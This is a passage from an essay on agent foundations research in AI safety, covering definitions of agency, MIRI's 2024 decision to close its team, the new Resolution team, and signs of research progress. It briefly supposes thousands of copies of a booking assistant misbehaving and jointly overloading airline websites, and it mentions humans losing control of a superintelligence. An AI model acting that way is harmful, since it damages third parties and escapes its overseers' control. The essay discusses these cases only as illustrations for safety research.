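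Fifty years passed between Lamarck's main book on evolution (1809), which gave a partly correct account of adaptation, and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). The author suggested that this gap was short, but it would be far too long if superintelligence were a few years away. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796 without any of these theories, but he could learn from many cases. Many safety researchers doubt that people would get a second attempt after losing control of a superintelligence.

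Both sides also use the Moon landing as an analogy. The author calls AI safety an engineering problem with a definite goal, and thinks researchers should tackle the obstacles to that goal directly. Rice and Manheim report that supporters of MIRI's approach compare aligning AI without understanding agency to trying to reach the Moon without calculus. A critic in the discussion put safety research at about the level of Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, which relates a rocket's gain in speed to the fuel it burns and was published in 1903, 66 years before the landing. The Apollo engineers could divide their task into separate problems because they already had Newton's mechanics, but the analogy doesn't show whether safety researchers have an equivalent.

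In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) prefers to compare the field with the theory of computation, which Alan Turing and others developed in the 1930s by reasoning rather than experiment. Altair, who works at the research group Dovetail, thinks researchers have already seen enough agents and now need to understand what they have seen. A critic replied that people remember the abstract mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Computation may also have been unusually easy to define.

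Mathematicians trust the definition of computation partly because several definitions, developed in very different ways, turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Definitions of agency have not converged in this way, and they still differ on whether a thermostat is an agent.

### Different agents for different explanations

A pluralist can accept this disagreement, because different notions of agent may suit different explanations. Biologists likewise use more than one definition of species. Defining a species by which animals can interbreed works well for mammals but not for bacteria, which reproduce without mating, so biologists often group bacteria by genetic similarity.

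The travel company with the booking assistant could be one agent or many, depending on the question. An economist who wants to predict its prices can treat the company as a single agent that seeks profit. If thousands of copies of the assistant have started to misbehave, an engineer has to find each running copy. Even judgments about safety can differ, since each copy could serve its own customer faithfully while all of them together overload the airlines' websites.

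One commenter in the discussion of the slogan treats agents as a loose cluster of things that learn and plan in order to steer towards narrow targets. When asked to classify a long list, the commenter counted a dog, the company Amazon and a chat model as agents, but not evolution, and said that treating the United Kingdom as an agent is sometimes useful. The commenter would rather discuss the safety-relevant properties of particular systems than argue over such cases.

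Pluralism about agency creates extra work because a theorem about one kind of agent may be false of another. For example, the theorems about world models are false of agents with a single goal. Pluralists therefore have to show which notion fits a system before applying a result to it, and check again when the system gets new tools. They also need to show that each notion explains something the others do not, or they could defend any definition.

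### MIRI's change of course

In June 2024, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team, but as AI advanced rapidly they grew more pessimistic that its work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as a separately funded group, but decided against both. According to its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI now wanted to convince policymakers and the public that frontier AI development needed to be shut down.

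MIRI's stated reason was about timing and did not imply that the questions were meaningless or unanswerable. One reader objected that a pause in AI development is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, so an organisation campaigning for a pause should want to keep such research going. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI would still sponsor some alignment research, but that its leaders had too little hope for this kind to keep supporting it. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process had taken up much of his research time that year.

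The work continued elsewhere. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation, reported that its American sister project had hired researchers to work on the learning-theoretic approach, which studies agents through the mathematics of learning. LessWrong's *Agent foundations* listing includes a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory, announced in April 2025. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false, a problem that embedded agents face. Some of the most substantial recent results came from outside these groups, including the theorems about world models that Richens, Everitt and others proved at Google DeepMind.

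Dovetail has been studying whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure. Its wiki page *Deconfusion* says the field's attempt to define the right formal objects "hasn't succeeded yet". Altair wrote in the discussion of his 2025 post that after more than three years he still had no theory ready to check against reality.

Several former members of MIRI's team have since moved to Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the startup Timaeus launched under the name Sequent. Clark (2026) reported the launch that June in *Import AI 461*. Resolution has since received $160 million from the funder Coefficient Giving (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Of this, $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and need for computing power. The grant covers many kinds of alignment research, so it does not measure support for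 agent foundations alone.

The new team is Demski, Jeremy Gillen, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They are working on a theory of concepts, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority. He largely shares MIRI's view of the timing, but thinks some researchers should keep building the knowledge that alignment will need.

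### When AI systems can prove the theorems

AI might shorten the time this research needs, because AI systems now prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In its launch post, Resolution mentions the disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. But it adds that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models do not yet have the judgement of the best researchers. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026) goes further, calling theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its real product.

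The forum post *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* argues that proofs that are easy to produce help safety more than capabilities. Developers can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping what works, but a safety method has to work every time, and a proof can provide that kind of assurance. Commenters replied that theory could also lead to better training methods. One thought that solving almost any well-defined mathematical problem would not help much with advanced AI, because nobody knows how to turn the important questions into mathematics.

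Proofs that are easy to produce could still make definitions quicker to test. A program might immediately find that a Builder's definition applies to every stone, although somebody would still have to recognise this as a fault.

Researchers report mixed results. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, one theorist said models were good at finding known facts, writing code and sometimes combining known facts into a proof, but almost always useless for novel ideas. Asked later about newer models, the theorist's colleague said they had improved at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was too soon to judge the rest.

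Models can at least propose problems. In the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, Levine reports that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems while he was writing his survey. Another commenter warned that many problems in agent foundations are too hard or not yet well defined. One example is how an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill should reason about taking the one its own program rules out. Researchers have to decide what a sensible answer would look like before anyone can prove a theorem about such cases.

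### Signs of progress and signs of stalling

The UK's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first round of grants. UK AISI, the government institute that runs the project, assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. These criteria help a funder choose among proposals, but conceptual work can look promising for years without producing useful results.

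A commenter on Altair's earlier plan, *My research agenda in agent foundations*, asked how anyone would know whether such work was making real progress. Another warned that demanding quick feedback would push researchers towards easy questions, and cited Einstein, who began puzzling over light at 16 and took about ten years to produce a theory. A funder can allow for this by looking for signs of progress that appear before a theory is complete.

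These suggest that the work is succeeding:

- **Definitions developed separately turn out to be equivalent**, as happened with computation.
- **A definition gives sensible answers in cases its inventor did not consider.** Altair keeps a list of test cases that includes a ball rolling downhill, a bottle cap and biological evolution. A new definition should also face cases chosen by somebody else.
- **The theory makes a prediction about existing systems that could have been wrong.** One commenter on Altair's 2025 post had predicted from the theory of ideal learning that language models could, without further training, predict the output of randomly chosen programs reasonably well. The commenter reports that an experiment seems to confirm this.
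- **Somebody outside the field uses a result**, for example to redesign a safety test or abandon an unsafe plan. A proof that some approach cannot work counts too.

Other signs suggest that it is stalling:

- **Each counterexample leads to another clause in the definition but no new prediction.**
- **Theory moves faster than planned while applications fall behind.** John Wentworth has described this pattern as a possible warning that a theory is losing touch with reality.
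- **Researchers cannot name any result that would make them change direction.**
- **Deadlines pass and nobody revises the plan.** Altair started in 2022 and expected to have enough material for a paper after three years. He hoped for a substantial body of results, even if they were negative, after six, which gives him until the end of 2027.
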